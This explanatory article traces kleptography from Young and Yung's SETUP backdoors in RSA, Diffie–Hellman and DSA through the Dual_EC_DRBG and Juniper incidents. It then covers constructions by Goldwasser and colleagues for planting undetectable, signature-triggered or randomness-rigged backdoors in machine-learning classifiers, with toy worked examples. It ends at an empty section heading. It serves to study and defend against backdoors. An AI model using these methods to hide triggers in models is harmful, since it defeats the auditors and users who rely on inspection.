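# Kleptography as a precedent for undetectable backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI

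## How Young and Yung hid backdoors inside cryptographic devices (1996–1997)

Kleptography is the study of stealing information from cryptographic systems by hiding backdoors in them. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret, the backdoor key, make a system misbehave or leak information. The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung founded the field in 1996 and 1997. They showed that the maker of an encryption device could build it to leak its users' private keys through output that looks ordinary, and that anyone else who took the device apart could not exploit the leak. The best-known suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a US government standard. Researchers have since applied related ideas to trained machine-learning models.

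### The cryptography involved

In public-key cryptography, each user publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The holder can also use the private key to create a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

Such systems rest on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For instance, multiplying two primes p and q is easy, but as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer cannot feasibly recover them from the product n = pq if they are large enough. The RSA cryptosystem relies on this difficulty, because n is part of the public key and anyone who can factor n can compute the private key.

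Diffie–Hellman key exchange uses a different one-way function, exponentiation modulo a prime (taking the remainder after division by that prime). Alice and Bob publicly agree on a prime p and a base g. Alice picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p. Bob picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each raises the other's message to their own secret power, and both arrive at g^(ab) mod p, their shared key. An eavesdropper sees both messages but has no known efficient way to compute the shared key from them, or to recover a from g^a mod p (the discrete logarithm problem).

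Two sources of output are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. One source may contain a pattern that the other lacks, as long as no feasible computation can find it.

### Sealed chips and subliminal channels

Capstone, a chip from the US National Security Agency (NSA), prompted the first paper. It combined an encryption algorithm with digital signatures, key exchange and a random number generator, according to a fact sheet of 30 April 1993, *CAPSTONE CHIP TECHNOLOGY*. Capstone used the same encryption algorithm, Skipjack, as a simpler chip called Clipper. The companion sheet, *CLIPPER CHIP TECHNOLOGY*, lists Skipjack's classification as SECRET and resistance to reverse engineering by "a very sophisticated, well funded adversary" as a feature of Clipper. The public standard for this technology,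 NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), also left out the details of the algorithm, which was "referenced, but not specified".

Both chips included key escrow, which the government had publicly announced and which let the authorities decrypt traffic when they had legal authorisation. In *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography: Should We Trust Capstone?*, Young and Yung (1996) examined what else a sealed chip could do without the user knowing. Tamper resistance protects a user's keys from thieves, but it also stops the user from checking what the chip computes.

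Young and Yung had a precedent for hiding messages in cryptographic output. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories had discovered what he named subliminal channels while working on arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to a protocol the United States was considering in 1978. The protocol would have relied on digitally signed messages to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

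The simplest channel carries one bit. Each message has two valid encryptions, and the sender signals a 0 or a 1 to the receiver by choosing between them. Both decrypt to the same text, so an inspector who decrypts the message finds exactly what he expected. Signatures can carry far more bits. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, considered a scheme by Taher ElGamal in which the signer draws a fresh random number for every signature. Simmons replaced the random number with the covert message. The signature still verifies, and a receiver who knows the signing key can solve for the message.

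That receiver has to know the signing key, which is a serious drawback for someone hiding such a channel in a mass-produced device, because a reverse engineer could find any secret that the device shares with the attacker. Young and Yung found a way to do without the shared secret.

### A backdoor that holds only a public key

The easy way to rig a sealed device is to make its random numbers predictable. In *The Dark Side of Cryptography*, Esslinger describes a key generator that starts from a seed known to the attacker, who can then recompute every "random" prime and so every private key. But the seed is stored in the code, so anyone who opens one device can recompute the keys too. In *Kleptography*, the slides for a later lecture, Yung rejects such tricks as easy to reverse-engineer, often detectable from inputs and outputs, and damaging to everybody's security at once.

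Young and Yung's alternative is the Secretly Embedded Trapdoor with Universal Protection, or SETUP: a backdoor that contains only the attacker's public key. Young and Yung, in *The Prevalence of Kleptographic Attacks on Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, a paper for the CRYPTO conference of 1997, define it as a modification of a publicly specified cryptosystem C into a version C′ that meets six conditions:

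1. C′ accepts the inputs that the specification of C prescribes.
2. C′ runs efficiently and uses the attacker's public encryption function, which it contains.
3. C′ does not contain the matching private decryption function, which only the attacker knows.
4. The outputs of C′ conform to the specification of C, yet the attacker can easily derive bits of the user's secret key from them.
5. Nobody but the attacker can efficiently distinguish the outputs of C′ from those of C.
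6. Users who discover the mechanism in the device and learn exactly how it works still cannot determine past or future keys.

These conditions describe a regular SETUP. Young and Yung (1997) define the other two grades in *Kleptography*, a paper that shares its title with Yung's lecture. In a weak SETUP, the fifth condition fails only for the device's owner, who can use the private key to notice something wrong. In a strong SETUP, users cannot steal keys even if they take the device apart completely between uses. If the device applies the mechanism only some of the time, they also cannot tell which keys carry it.

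ElGamal's systems include an example of each. In the 1996 attack on his signatures, the device computed each new random number by raising the attacker's public key Y to the power of the previous one. An outsider could not detect this, but the owner could use the private key to recover the random numbers from the signatures, undo the exponentiation, and get the same Y every time, so the SETUP was weak. Adding secret constants and a hash function with a hidden seed made it regular, because the owner could no longer run this check without opening the device. ElGamal encryption has a strong SETUP, because no efficient method is known for recovering the random numbers from the ciphertexts, even with the private key. Young and Yung left open whether ElGamal signatures have a strong SETUP.

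The 1997 papers also measure how much a SETUP leaks. A SETUP with (m, n)-leakage bandwidth leaks m secrets over n outputs of the device, so a (1, 2) scheme leaks one secret for every two messages or signatures.

### Hiding half of a private key in the public one

The first SETUP that Young and Yung presented attacks RSA key generation. An honest device draws two random primes and multiplies them. In the simplified version from Yung's slides, the rigged device generates a 2,048-bit key as follows, using an attacker's public key of 1,024 bits:

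1. It draws a random number s and computes p = H(s), where H is a one-way hash function, repeating this until p is prime.
2. It encrypts s with the attacker's public key, which gives a ciphertext c.
3. It appends 1,024 random bits to c and divides the resulting number by p, which gives a quotient q and a remainder r. If q is not prime, it starts again.
4. It publishes n = pq as the user's public key.

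The product pq equals the long number from step 3 minus r. Because r is only half as long as that number, subtracting it changes the upper half by at most a borrow of 1. The upper half of the user's public key is therefore c, the encryption of a number that hashes to p, or c minus 1 if there was a borrow. The attacker looks up the key and decrypts both its upper half and that value plus 1. Hashing the two results gives two candidates for p, one of which divides n.

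This first attack had flaws. The attacker's key is half the length of the user's, so it is easier to break, and anyone who factored it could break every key the rigged devices had generated. In *Malicious Cryptography* (2005), Young and Yung also acknowledge that the 1996 version drew its primes from a skewed distribution, which later versions corrected. In the simplified recipe, one source of bias is that the ciphertext c is always smaller than the attacker's modulus, so the upper half of the user's key never exceeds that modulus, while an honest key's upper half often would.

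The rigged generator's running time is another weakness. Roughly one in 710 numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, so an honest generator needs about 1,400 attempts to find two primes, leaving aside shortcuts such as skipping even numbers. The rigged one has to discard p whenever q turns out to be composite, so it needs about 710 × 710 attempts, or half a million. Young and Yung conceded in 2005 that their improved generator also differs from an honest one in expected running time. Their definition compares only outputs, so it doesn't rule out this difference.

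### The discrete-logarithm attack

RSA keys have plenty of room for a hidden message, since a designer can fix half the bits of n and still get a valid key. Diffie–Hellman messages don't have comparable room, so in 1997 Young and Yung used two successive runs of the device, with the first message containing what the attacker needs to break the second.

The attacker picks a private key X and puts only the public key Y = g^X mod p in Alice's device. On first use, the device draws a random secret c₁, sends g^c₁ and keeps c₁ in memory. On second use, instead of drawing a new random secret as it should, the device computes c₂ = H(Y^c₁) and sends g^c₂. The attacker, who has been listening, raises the first message to the power X. This gives Y^c₁, because (g^c₁)^X = (g^X)^c₁, and the attacker hashes it to get c₂.

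An example with small numbers shows the whole mechanism. Let p = 23 and g = 5, and let the toy hash function be H(z) = z + 5, which is not one-way.

- The attacker picks X = 6. The public key is Y = 5^6 mod 23 = 8, and the device contains the 8 but not the 6.
- On first use the device draws c₁ = 15 and sends 5^15 mod 23 = 19.
- On second use it computes 8^15 mod 23 = 2, sets c₂ = 2 + 5 = 7, and sends 5^7 mod 23 = 17.
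- The attacker takes the 19 from the first exchange, computes 19^6 mod 23 = 2, and adds 5 to get c₂ = 7.

Suppose Bob's secret in the second exchange is 3, so he sends 5^3 mod 23 = 10. Alice's device computes the shared key as 10^7 mod 23 = 14, and Bob computes it as 17^3 mod 23 = 14. The attacker has both the 10 and the 7, and so can compute the same key.

Even if a reverse engineer opens the device and finds the 8 and the hash function, he would still have to compute g^(X·c₁) from Y = g^X and the recorded message g^c₁ to recover past keys. This is the same problem that protects Diffie–Hellman. He can solve it by hand for p = 23 by trying every exponent, but this is infeasible for a prime hundreds of digits long. In effect, the device runs a secret key exchange with the attacker, using Alice's first message as its half. Yung counts this as a third exchange taking place inside the other two.

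The protection fails for one secret if the reverse engineer reads the memory while c₁ is still there, because he can then compute c₂ himself. Yung also describes a chained version in which the device derives c₃ from c₂ in the same way, c₄ from c₃, and so on. This version leaks t secrets in t + 1 exchanges, but someone who reads the memory once can compute all the later secrets in the chain. Dual_EC_DRBG has the same chained structure.

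The full version in the 1997 papers hashes a more complicated number than Y^c₁, namely

z = g^(c₁ − W·t) · Y^(−a·c₁ − b) mod p,

where a, b and the odd number W are fixed constants and t is a random bit. The attacker reconstructs z for t = 0, checks whether it yields the second message, and if it does not, divides by g^W and tries again. H is now a pseudorandom function with a hidden seed. These additions make detection harder for an owner who knows both c₁ and c₂. The papers also place conditions on the constants so that c₂ can take any value in its range. The toy example fails that test: the powers of 8 modulo 23 take only 11 of the 22 possible values, so half the possible second secrets never occur.

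Young and Yung call the relation between the two messages a discrete-log kleptogram. At CRYPTO 1997, they identified other systems that reveal a power of g: ElGamal and Schnorr signatures, elliptic-curve systems and, less obviously, the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a US government standard. A DSA signature contains only a 160-bit value derived from g^k mod p, where k is the random number for that signature, and 160 bits are too few for the attack. But anyone who verifies the signature computes g^k mod p in full. The device can therefore use one signature to leak the k of the next, and with that k the attacker can solve a single linear equation for the user's private key.

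So two signatures are enough to leak the key if the designer knows in advance which p, q and g the user will have. An extended version leaks 80 bits of key and 80 bits of the sender's choosing per signature, compared with about 14 bits for a channel that Simmons found in DSA in 1993. As its fact sheet states, Capstone used DSA and did not implement RSA, so this attack was a threat to it but the attack on RSA keys was not. A chip like Capstone could therefore have leaked keys this way, but this is no evidence that Capstone did.

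### Normal-looking outputs and exclusive use

A SETUP has two distinct properties. Its outputs look normal, and its use is exclusive, meaning that someone who finds and fully understands the backdoor still cannot use it without the key. In 2005, Young and Yung defined a separate game to test each property. In the first, an inquirer receives two key generators, exactly one of them rigged, and must identify the rigged one from the key pairs they produce. In the second, an eavesdropper who sees only public keys from a rigged generator must work out one of the private keys. Both players know the full SETUP algorithm but may not open the particular devices being tested.

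Either property can exist without the other. Young and Yung mention a DSA device that stores the attacker's private key X as well as the public one. It also leaks the user's key over two signatures and lets users choose their own p, q and g. Its outputs don't reveal the backdoor, but a reverse engineer who extracts X can steal every user's key just as the attacker does, so Young and Yung do not count it as a SETUP. The weak SETUP for ElGamal signatures is the opposite case. The device's owner can detect it from the signatures and even compute Y, but cannot exploit it without X.

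Exclusive use of the backdoor depends on a hard mathematical problem, and it holds even after someone opens the device. Normal-looking output hides the backdoor only from people who examine the output alone. Someone who reads the code can find the attack by understanding one line, which raises an unexplained constant to a stored power where the specification calls for a fresh random number. Even a strong SETUP hides only which keys the mechanism has affected, and Yung acknowledges that a successful reverse engineer may learn that the device runs a different algorithm.

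In principle, then, inspection solves the problem for anyone who can open the device and read what is inside. Young and Yung doubted that many people would do so. In 2005 they extended their idea of a black box to include available code that nobody scrutinises. Their example was an open-source signature program in which the cryptographer Phong Nguyen had found an error the year before. The error was accidental and unrelated to kleptography, but it made the private key recoverable from a single signature.

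## Dual_EC_DRBG: a suspected backdoor in a public standard (2004–2016)

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the complete description of Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) in 2006, including the two constants on which the suspected backdoor depends. Such a backdoor would not have needed a sealed chip to hide it, because nobody could tell from the constants whether someone held a backdoor key.

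### Why a predictable generator breaks encryption

Computers usually make random numbers by collecting a little physical randomness and expanding it with a deterministic algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator computes each output from a secret internal state, then updates that state. Because both steps are deterministic, anyone who learns the state can compute all later output.

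Some of that output is public. In TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, a server begins each connection by sending unencrypted random bytes to make the connection unique. It may then use the same generator to pick its secret Diffie–Hellman number. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the essential requirement that nobody should be able to work back from the generator's output to its state. An attacker who can do that can use the public bytes to compute the server's secret number and derive the key for the connection. The attacker can do this years later from recorded traffic.

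### From one output to the next state

Dual EC does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, here the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a prime. A rule for adding points turns any two of them into a third, and sQ stands for the point Q added to itself s times. Computing sQ is easy, but recovering s from Q and sQ requires solving the elliptic-curve version of the discrete logarithm problem.

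The standard fixes two points, P and Q. On the curve P-256, the state s is a 256-bit number. Writing x(R) for the x-coordinate of a point R, the generator repeats two operations:

1. It outputs x(sQ) without the top 16 bits, which leaves 30 bytes.
2. It replaces s with x(sP).

Some number d satisfies P = dQ, because the curve has a prime number of points. An outsider would have to solve a discrete logarithm to find d, but whoever chose the points could have picked d first and computed one point from the other.

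Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed in 2007 what d makes possible. An attacker who knows d and sees one 30-byte output proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker tries all 2^16 = 65,536 values for the missing 16 bits. About half give an x-coordinate that occurs on the curve, which leaves some 2^15 candidates. Each x-coordinate belongs to two points, (x, y) and (x, −y), but both lead to the same answer, so one is enough.
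2. The attacker multiplies each candidate by d. For the right candidate, sQ, the result is d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and x(sP) is the generator's next state.
3. The attacker computes the next output from each candidate state and compares it with the bytes that actually follow.

*On the Possibility of a Back Door* reports experiments in which Shumow and Ferguson used their own Q and always identified the generator's state from 32 bytes of output.

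The same steps work on the small curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with Q = (5, 1), d = 6 and no truncation, so that P = 6Q = (16, 13). If the state is 3, the generator outputs x(3Q) = 10 and moves to x(3P) = 5. The attacker sees the 10 and solves the curve equation to get the point (10, 6). Multiplying it by 6 gives (5, 16), so the next state is 5 and the next output will be x(5Q) = 9.

This is Young and Yung's discrete-logarithm attack of 1997 in different notation:

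| Attack on Diffie–Hellman (1997) | Dual EC |
|---|---|
| base g | point Q |
| attacker's public key Y = g^X | point P = dQ |
| attacker's private key X | d |
| device's first secret c₁ | current state s |
| first message g^c₁ | output x(sQ), less 16 bits |
| Y^c₁, which the device computes | sP |
| second secret H(Y^c₁) | next state x(sP) |
| attacker's step (g^c₁)^X = Y^c₁ | d(sQ) = sP |

Young and Yung's device secretly departs from its published specification, but a Dual EC device with a backdoor follows its specification exactly. An honest designer would have chosen Q at random. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues point out in an early draft of *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that a Q computed from a secret d has the same distribution as a random one. Full inspection therefore shows that a key could exist, but not whether anyone has it.

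Dropping only 16 bits leaves a slight bias in Dual EC's output, so even outsiders could distinguish it from random data. Checkoway and colleagues measured the bias on two million blocks by counting the curve points compatible with each block. The average was 65,536.78 for Dual EC and 65,536.02 for random data, with a standard deviation of about 256 for both. An eavesdropper would need tens or hundreds of thousands of connections to notice the difference, and would learn only that the device runs Dual EC.

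### Early warnings and adoption

Dual EC appeared in a June 2004 draft from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and Don Johnson of Entrust presented it at a NIST workshop that July. In October, in emails that Bernstein and colleagues reproduce, NIST's John Kelsey asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that Q could also be generated in a canonical way, but that the NSA had stopped the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

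Others understood it within months. Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom, who took part in the ANSI discussions, filed a provisional patent application in January 2005 that covered both exploiting and avoiding the backdoor. They apparently did not report the problem to ANSI, but according to Kelsey, Ferguson did later that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification.

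NIST then added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but in the same document recommended against doing so. A separate rule, already in the 2004 draft, required the NSA's points in any product certified under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic modules.

In the spring of 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen published a paper criticising the bias in Dual EC's output, as did Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko. Dropping many more bits from each output would have reduced the bias and also closed the backdoor, but NIST adopted Dual EC unchanged in June. The Certicom application, which explained the backdoor, became public in July, but hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013.

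Shumow and Ferguson's talk at the CRYPTO conference in August 2007 finally drew attention to the problem. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor" and advised against any use of the generator. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm.

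Dozens of commercial products included Dual_EC_DRBG, even though it was far slower than the alternatives and most cryptographers had therefore assumed that nobody would use it. It was also the default generator in BSAFE, a cryptographic library that RSA Security sold to software developers.

In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. NIST soon advised against using Dual EC, and NIST's *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* removed it in April 2014, nine years after Ferguson's report to ANSI. The final revision followed in 2015. Each warning had established only that someone could hold the key, but NIST wanted evidence that someone did, which outsiders could not get from the algorithm itself.

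### What an attack costs

*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson et al., 2014) tested whether the backdoor would work against real software. The researchers did not know d, the secret number linking the standard's points, so they substituted their own points in four TLS libraries and attacked the modified versions with a cluster of 16 processors.

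| Library acting as server | What the attacker has to work with | Worst-case time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | a full 30-byte block | 0.04 |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 bytes | 63.96 |
| Windows SChannel | 28 bytes from an earlier connection | 62.97 |
| Windows SChannel | one connection's partly altered session identifier | 182.64 |
| OpenSSL, repaired | a full block, with little extra input to guess | 0.02 |
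| OpenSSL, repaired | a full block, with more extra input to guess | 83.32, doubling with each further unknown bit |

Most of the variation comes from how many consecutive output bytes each library reveals. The random field in a TLS greeting has only 28 bytes, so an attacker must guess 32 missing bits of the coordinate instead of 16, which takes about 65,000 times as much work. BSAFE for C draws its session identifier and random field one after the other, and together they always contain a complete output block.

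Even the slower attacks typically used no more than a dollar's worth of electricity. But small programming decisions greatly affected the attacks, and the certified OpenSSL version had a bug that stopped Dual EC from running, so the researchers had to fix it before attacking it. An internet scan also suggested that exposure on the ordinary web was limited, since only 386 of the 8 million servers contacted showed the fingerprint of BSAFE for Java.

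### Did the NSA keep the key?

The mathematics proves that whoever chose the points could have kept d, but nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency did so. No one has published d for the standard points or demonstrated a decryption that used it.

The evidence is circumstantial, but all of it supports the inference. Kelsey has said that the NSA supplied the design, and Johnson's email records that the agency blocked a safer way of choosing Q. The New York Times reported that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency engineered the weakness. The newspaper also reported that the agency privately called its promotion of the standard "a challenge in finesse". In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE.

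A March 2007 change to the standard is more ambiguous. The 2006 version let users mix extra input into the state before each request, which often stopped an attacker from following the generator from one request to the next. The revision added one more state update at the end of each request, and the attack worked again if the attacker could guess the input. The official reason was to protect earlier output if someone stole the state. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) proposes that the NSA noticed its backdoor had stopped working and persuaded NIST to repair it. None of Checkoway and colleagues' attacks depended on the change, so it is at most evidence of what someone may have intended.

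Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose anything so slow, and did not object to other people using their own points. This account is hard to reconcile with the certification rule and the reported payment. George also said that nobody had met his challenge to generate new points and show a real attack, but Checkoway and colleagues had posted such a demonstration the month before.

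RSA denied making a secret contract to include a generator it knew to be flawed, but it did not deny the payment. Its executive chairman, Art Coviello, said the default had helped customers meet government certification requirements. NIST said it would never deliberately weaken a standard. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, called the agency's continued support for Dual EC after the 2007 talk "regrettable", but did not say whether the agency held a key. A deliberate backdoor remains the best explanation of the record as a whole, but the evidence for it comes from documents and conduct, and the algorithm itself would look the same whether or not the backdoor was deliberate.

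### Juniper and the substituted constant

On 17 December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. The code let an eavesdropper decrypt virtual private network (VPN) connections, the encrypted links companies use between sites. Outside researchers began comparing the old software with the patched version, and a day later one of them found an error message about an "EC PRNG" that pointed to Dual EC (ImperialViolet, *Juniper*, 2015). Someone had replaced Juniper's Q with another point.

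Juniper had added Dual EC to ScreenOS in 2008, with a Q of its own in place of the NSA's. In 2013 the company assured customers that this was safe for two reasons: it had generated its own points, and it used the output only as input to a second generator, called X9.31. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, found that ScreenOS had been vulnerable since 2008 to anyone who knew the d for its Q. A later version of their paper, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), traces this to changes that Juniper made in a single release:

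- The routine that prepared X9.31 also set a shared loop counter to its final value, so the loop that should have run X9.31 ended before it began. The firewall sent out raw Dual EC output instead.
- Juniper lengthened the public random number in each VPN handshake from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26.
- The firewall began preparing these public numbers in advance, usually before the secret numbers for the same connection. An attacker could therefore often break a connection from its own traffic alone.

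The laboratory that certified ScreenOS did not notice that X9.31 never ran. It remains unknown how Juniper chose its Q and whether anyone knew the matching d.

In 2012 an intruder changed Juniper's source code, replacing only the x-coordinate of Q and the expected answer for the generator's self-test. Official releases carried the change for more than three years, and when Juniper issued its 2013 assurance, its products contained the intruder's Q. To confirm that such a change was enough, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted VPN connections in three configurations. In one common configuration, an attacker would also need to know or guess a password that the two ends share.

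*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* describes the intruder as "in essence swapping out the escrow key". Exclusive use protects a backdoor from people who read the code, but not from someone who can edit it, because that person can insert a new public key without learning the old private one. The swap was much easier to hide than a new backdoor, since Juniper's engineers had already built everything around the constant. Output from the altered firewalls was indistinguishable from output before the change, so no test of the output would have revealed the swap. Juniper's internal code review found it, but the first patch only restored the company's original Q. Juniper agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the research.

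Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributes the substitution to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Former employees told Bloomberg that Juniper had included the algorithm because the US Department of Defense insisted on it. The department declined to comment on its relationship with Juniper, and CyberScoop noted that the US government had published no assessment of who was responsible. If Bloomberg's account is right, hackers linked to the Chinese government got in through an algorithm that Juniper had included at the US government's request.

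### Verifiable constants and subverted components

The simplest remedy is to make the designer show where the constants came from. The designer publishes a seed, hashes it and uses the result as the x-coordinate of Q, and anyone can repeat the calculation. A designer who had computed Q from a secret d could not find a seed that hashes to it, because the hash function is one-way. This puts the burden of proof on the designer, whereas NIST's 2007 reply had left it with the critics. Certicom's patent application described the method in 2005, and it is essentially the idea that Johnson said he could not discuss.

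Shumow and Ferguson proposed two other repairs. Each copy of the generator could create its own random Q, or the generator could drop about half of each coordinate, which would raise the number of values an attacker must search from 2^16 to about 2^128. The Juniper researchers suggested hashing random output before publishing any of it, or using separate generators for public and secret values.

Hashing the output stops the known attack on Dual EC, but Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues proved in 2015 that no fixed public function, applied to the output, can make every backdoored generator safe. A designer who knows the function in advance can build a backdoor that still works after the function is applied.

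*Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015), which Yung co-wrote, got around this result by changing the generator's parameters instead of its output. In the paper's model, the attacker supplies every algorithm in the system, including the one that generates keys. A tester, called a watchdog, may query each program and compare its answers with the specification. The generator hashes the supplied parameter and uses only the result, so any relation the attacker built into the original value is lost. For Dual EC, this would roughly mean using the supplied Q to derive a new point whose d the attacker does not know.

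Russell and colleagues used the same approach to build a digital signature scheme that stays secure even when the attacker supplies the key generator. Their watchdog for signatures must be more powerful than the one for random numbers, because it also requires access to a transcript of the system in use. Both watchdogs depend on an exact specification of what each component should compute.

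## Undetectable backdoors in machine learning models (2022–2026)

Unlike a random number generator, a trained model has no specification that a tester can compare it with. Engineers train a classifier because they cannot write down the right answer for every input, so a buyer can only try it on examples. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can exploit this to hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

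### A bank buys a loan classifier

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The inputs are a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank checks the model's accuracy on held-out applications, which tests it well on typical customers but poorly on rare inputs. If Snoogle has planted a backdoor, it can sell a "profile-cleaning" service. The customer changes a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and the model approves the loan.

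In the formal version, an honest algorithm called Train produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. A backdoor consists of two further algorithms:

- Backdoor takes the place of Train. It produces a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key.
- Activate takes the key and an input x, and produces a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. Here x′ is the triggered input.

A backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers produced by Backdoor and Train are computationally indistinguishable. Black-box undetectability requires this to hold for a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers, while white-box undetectability requires it even for a tester who has the full description of the model, including every weight.

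A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not make it easier for anyone without the key to make new ones. The definition compares the difficulty with and without seeing them because ordinary classifiers already have adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Young and Yung's definition of a SETUP does not require non-replicability. The owner of a SETUP only has to eavesdrop, whereas Snoogle's customers give every triggered input to the bank, which can keep and study it.

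### A signature check inside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple but insecure design. The trainer divides the numbers in the input into n groups and picks a secret pattern of n bits. The rigged classifier checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, as the pattern prescribes. A given input matches a random pattern with probability 2^−n, but anyone who knows the pattern can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group. Because the pattern is stored in the network, anyone who inspects the network can find it.

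The real construction replaces the pattern with a digital signature. It treats the input as three parts: the main data w, one bit y, and a space σ with room for a signature. The network contains a public verification key and works as follows:

1. It checks whether σ is a valid signature of (w, y).
2. If it is, the answer is +1 when y is 0 and −1 when y is 1.
3. If it is not, the answer is whatever the original classifier h would have given.

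Snoogle triggers the backdoor by choosing y, signing (w, y) with its private key and writing the signature into σ. With an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

Without the private key, even someone who has read all the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which h and h̃ differ. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable. It is also non-replicable, because old signatures do not help anyone forge a new one. The construction works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist.

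White-box inspection, however, easily reveals the verification logic, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026). Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this logic in their general construction. They showed that one signature check fits into a network only four layers deep, where it might look more natural, but they could not prove that it would escape detection.

### Rigging only the random numbers

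The second construction applies to Random Fourier Features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, the trainer draws a random vector g from a Gaussian distribution and a random phase b. The unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input and g·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and x. Training sets only the output layer's weights, one for each hidden unit, and the classifier outputs the sign of the weighted sum.

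A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k as the key and draws each g so that g·k is extremely close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-periods, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum therefore changes sign, which flips the model's answer.

Two hidden units are enough to show this. Let k = (1, 0.5) and x = (0.2, 0.1), with both phases 0 and both output weights 1.

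| | g | g·k | Value at x | Value at x + k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (0.3, 2.4) | 1.5 | −0.309 | 0.309 |
| Unit 2 | (−1.1, 1.2) | −0.5 | 0.809 | −0.809 |
| Sum | | | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In this toy example the key is bigger than the input, and anyone could find it. When the number of inputs d is large, however, the key needs to change only about d^ε of them, for any small ε > 0 that the trainer fixes in advance. No efficient test can then tell the rigged vectors from Gaussian ones. Telling them from honestly generated ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), such as estimating the shortest distance between two points in a lattice.

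If these problems are hard, the backdoor is white-box undetectable, even to a client who also has the training data and the random numbers. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the source of randomness.

The weakness is that every triggered input is x + k. If the bank has both a customer's original form and the "cleaned" one, it can subtract the original from the cleaned version to get the key, and then trigger the backdoor on any application. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even someone without the key can efficiently outdo the trainer at producing adversarial examples, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

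### Half of a SETUP each

Young and Yung's rigged key generator produces keys that anyone can examine. In machine learning, the training program corresponds to the generator and the trained model to the keys. In this analogy, each construction provides one of the two things a SETUP offers.

| | SETUP | Signature check | Random Fourier Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the product look honest under full examination? | Yes | No, only under queries | Yes |
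| Does use stay exclusive once others understand the method and have seen it used? | Yes | Yes | No, one triggered input can give away the key |

The signature-check backdoor is a closer match if the model itself is compared with Young and Yung's chip. Like the chip, the model contains only a public key and behaves normally, and a reverse engineer who understands the backdoor still can't use it. But white-box undetectability is stricter than the standard Young and Yung set for the chip, which allowed a reverse engineer to see the mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

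They acknowledge the cryptographic precedent in one paragraph of related work, where they call Young and Yung's 1997 paper "prescient". In the same paragraph, they present the discovery of the Dual EC backdoor as a consequence of Snowden's revelations, but they cite Shumow and Ferguson's 2007 talk, which came six years before the leaks.

### Attempts to get both properties

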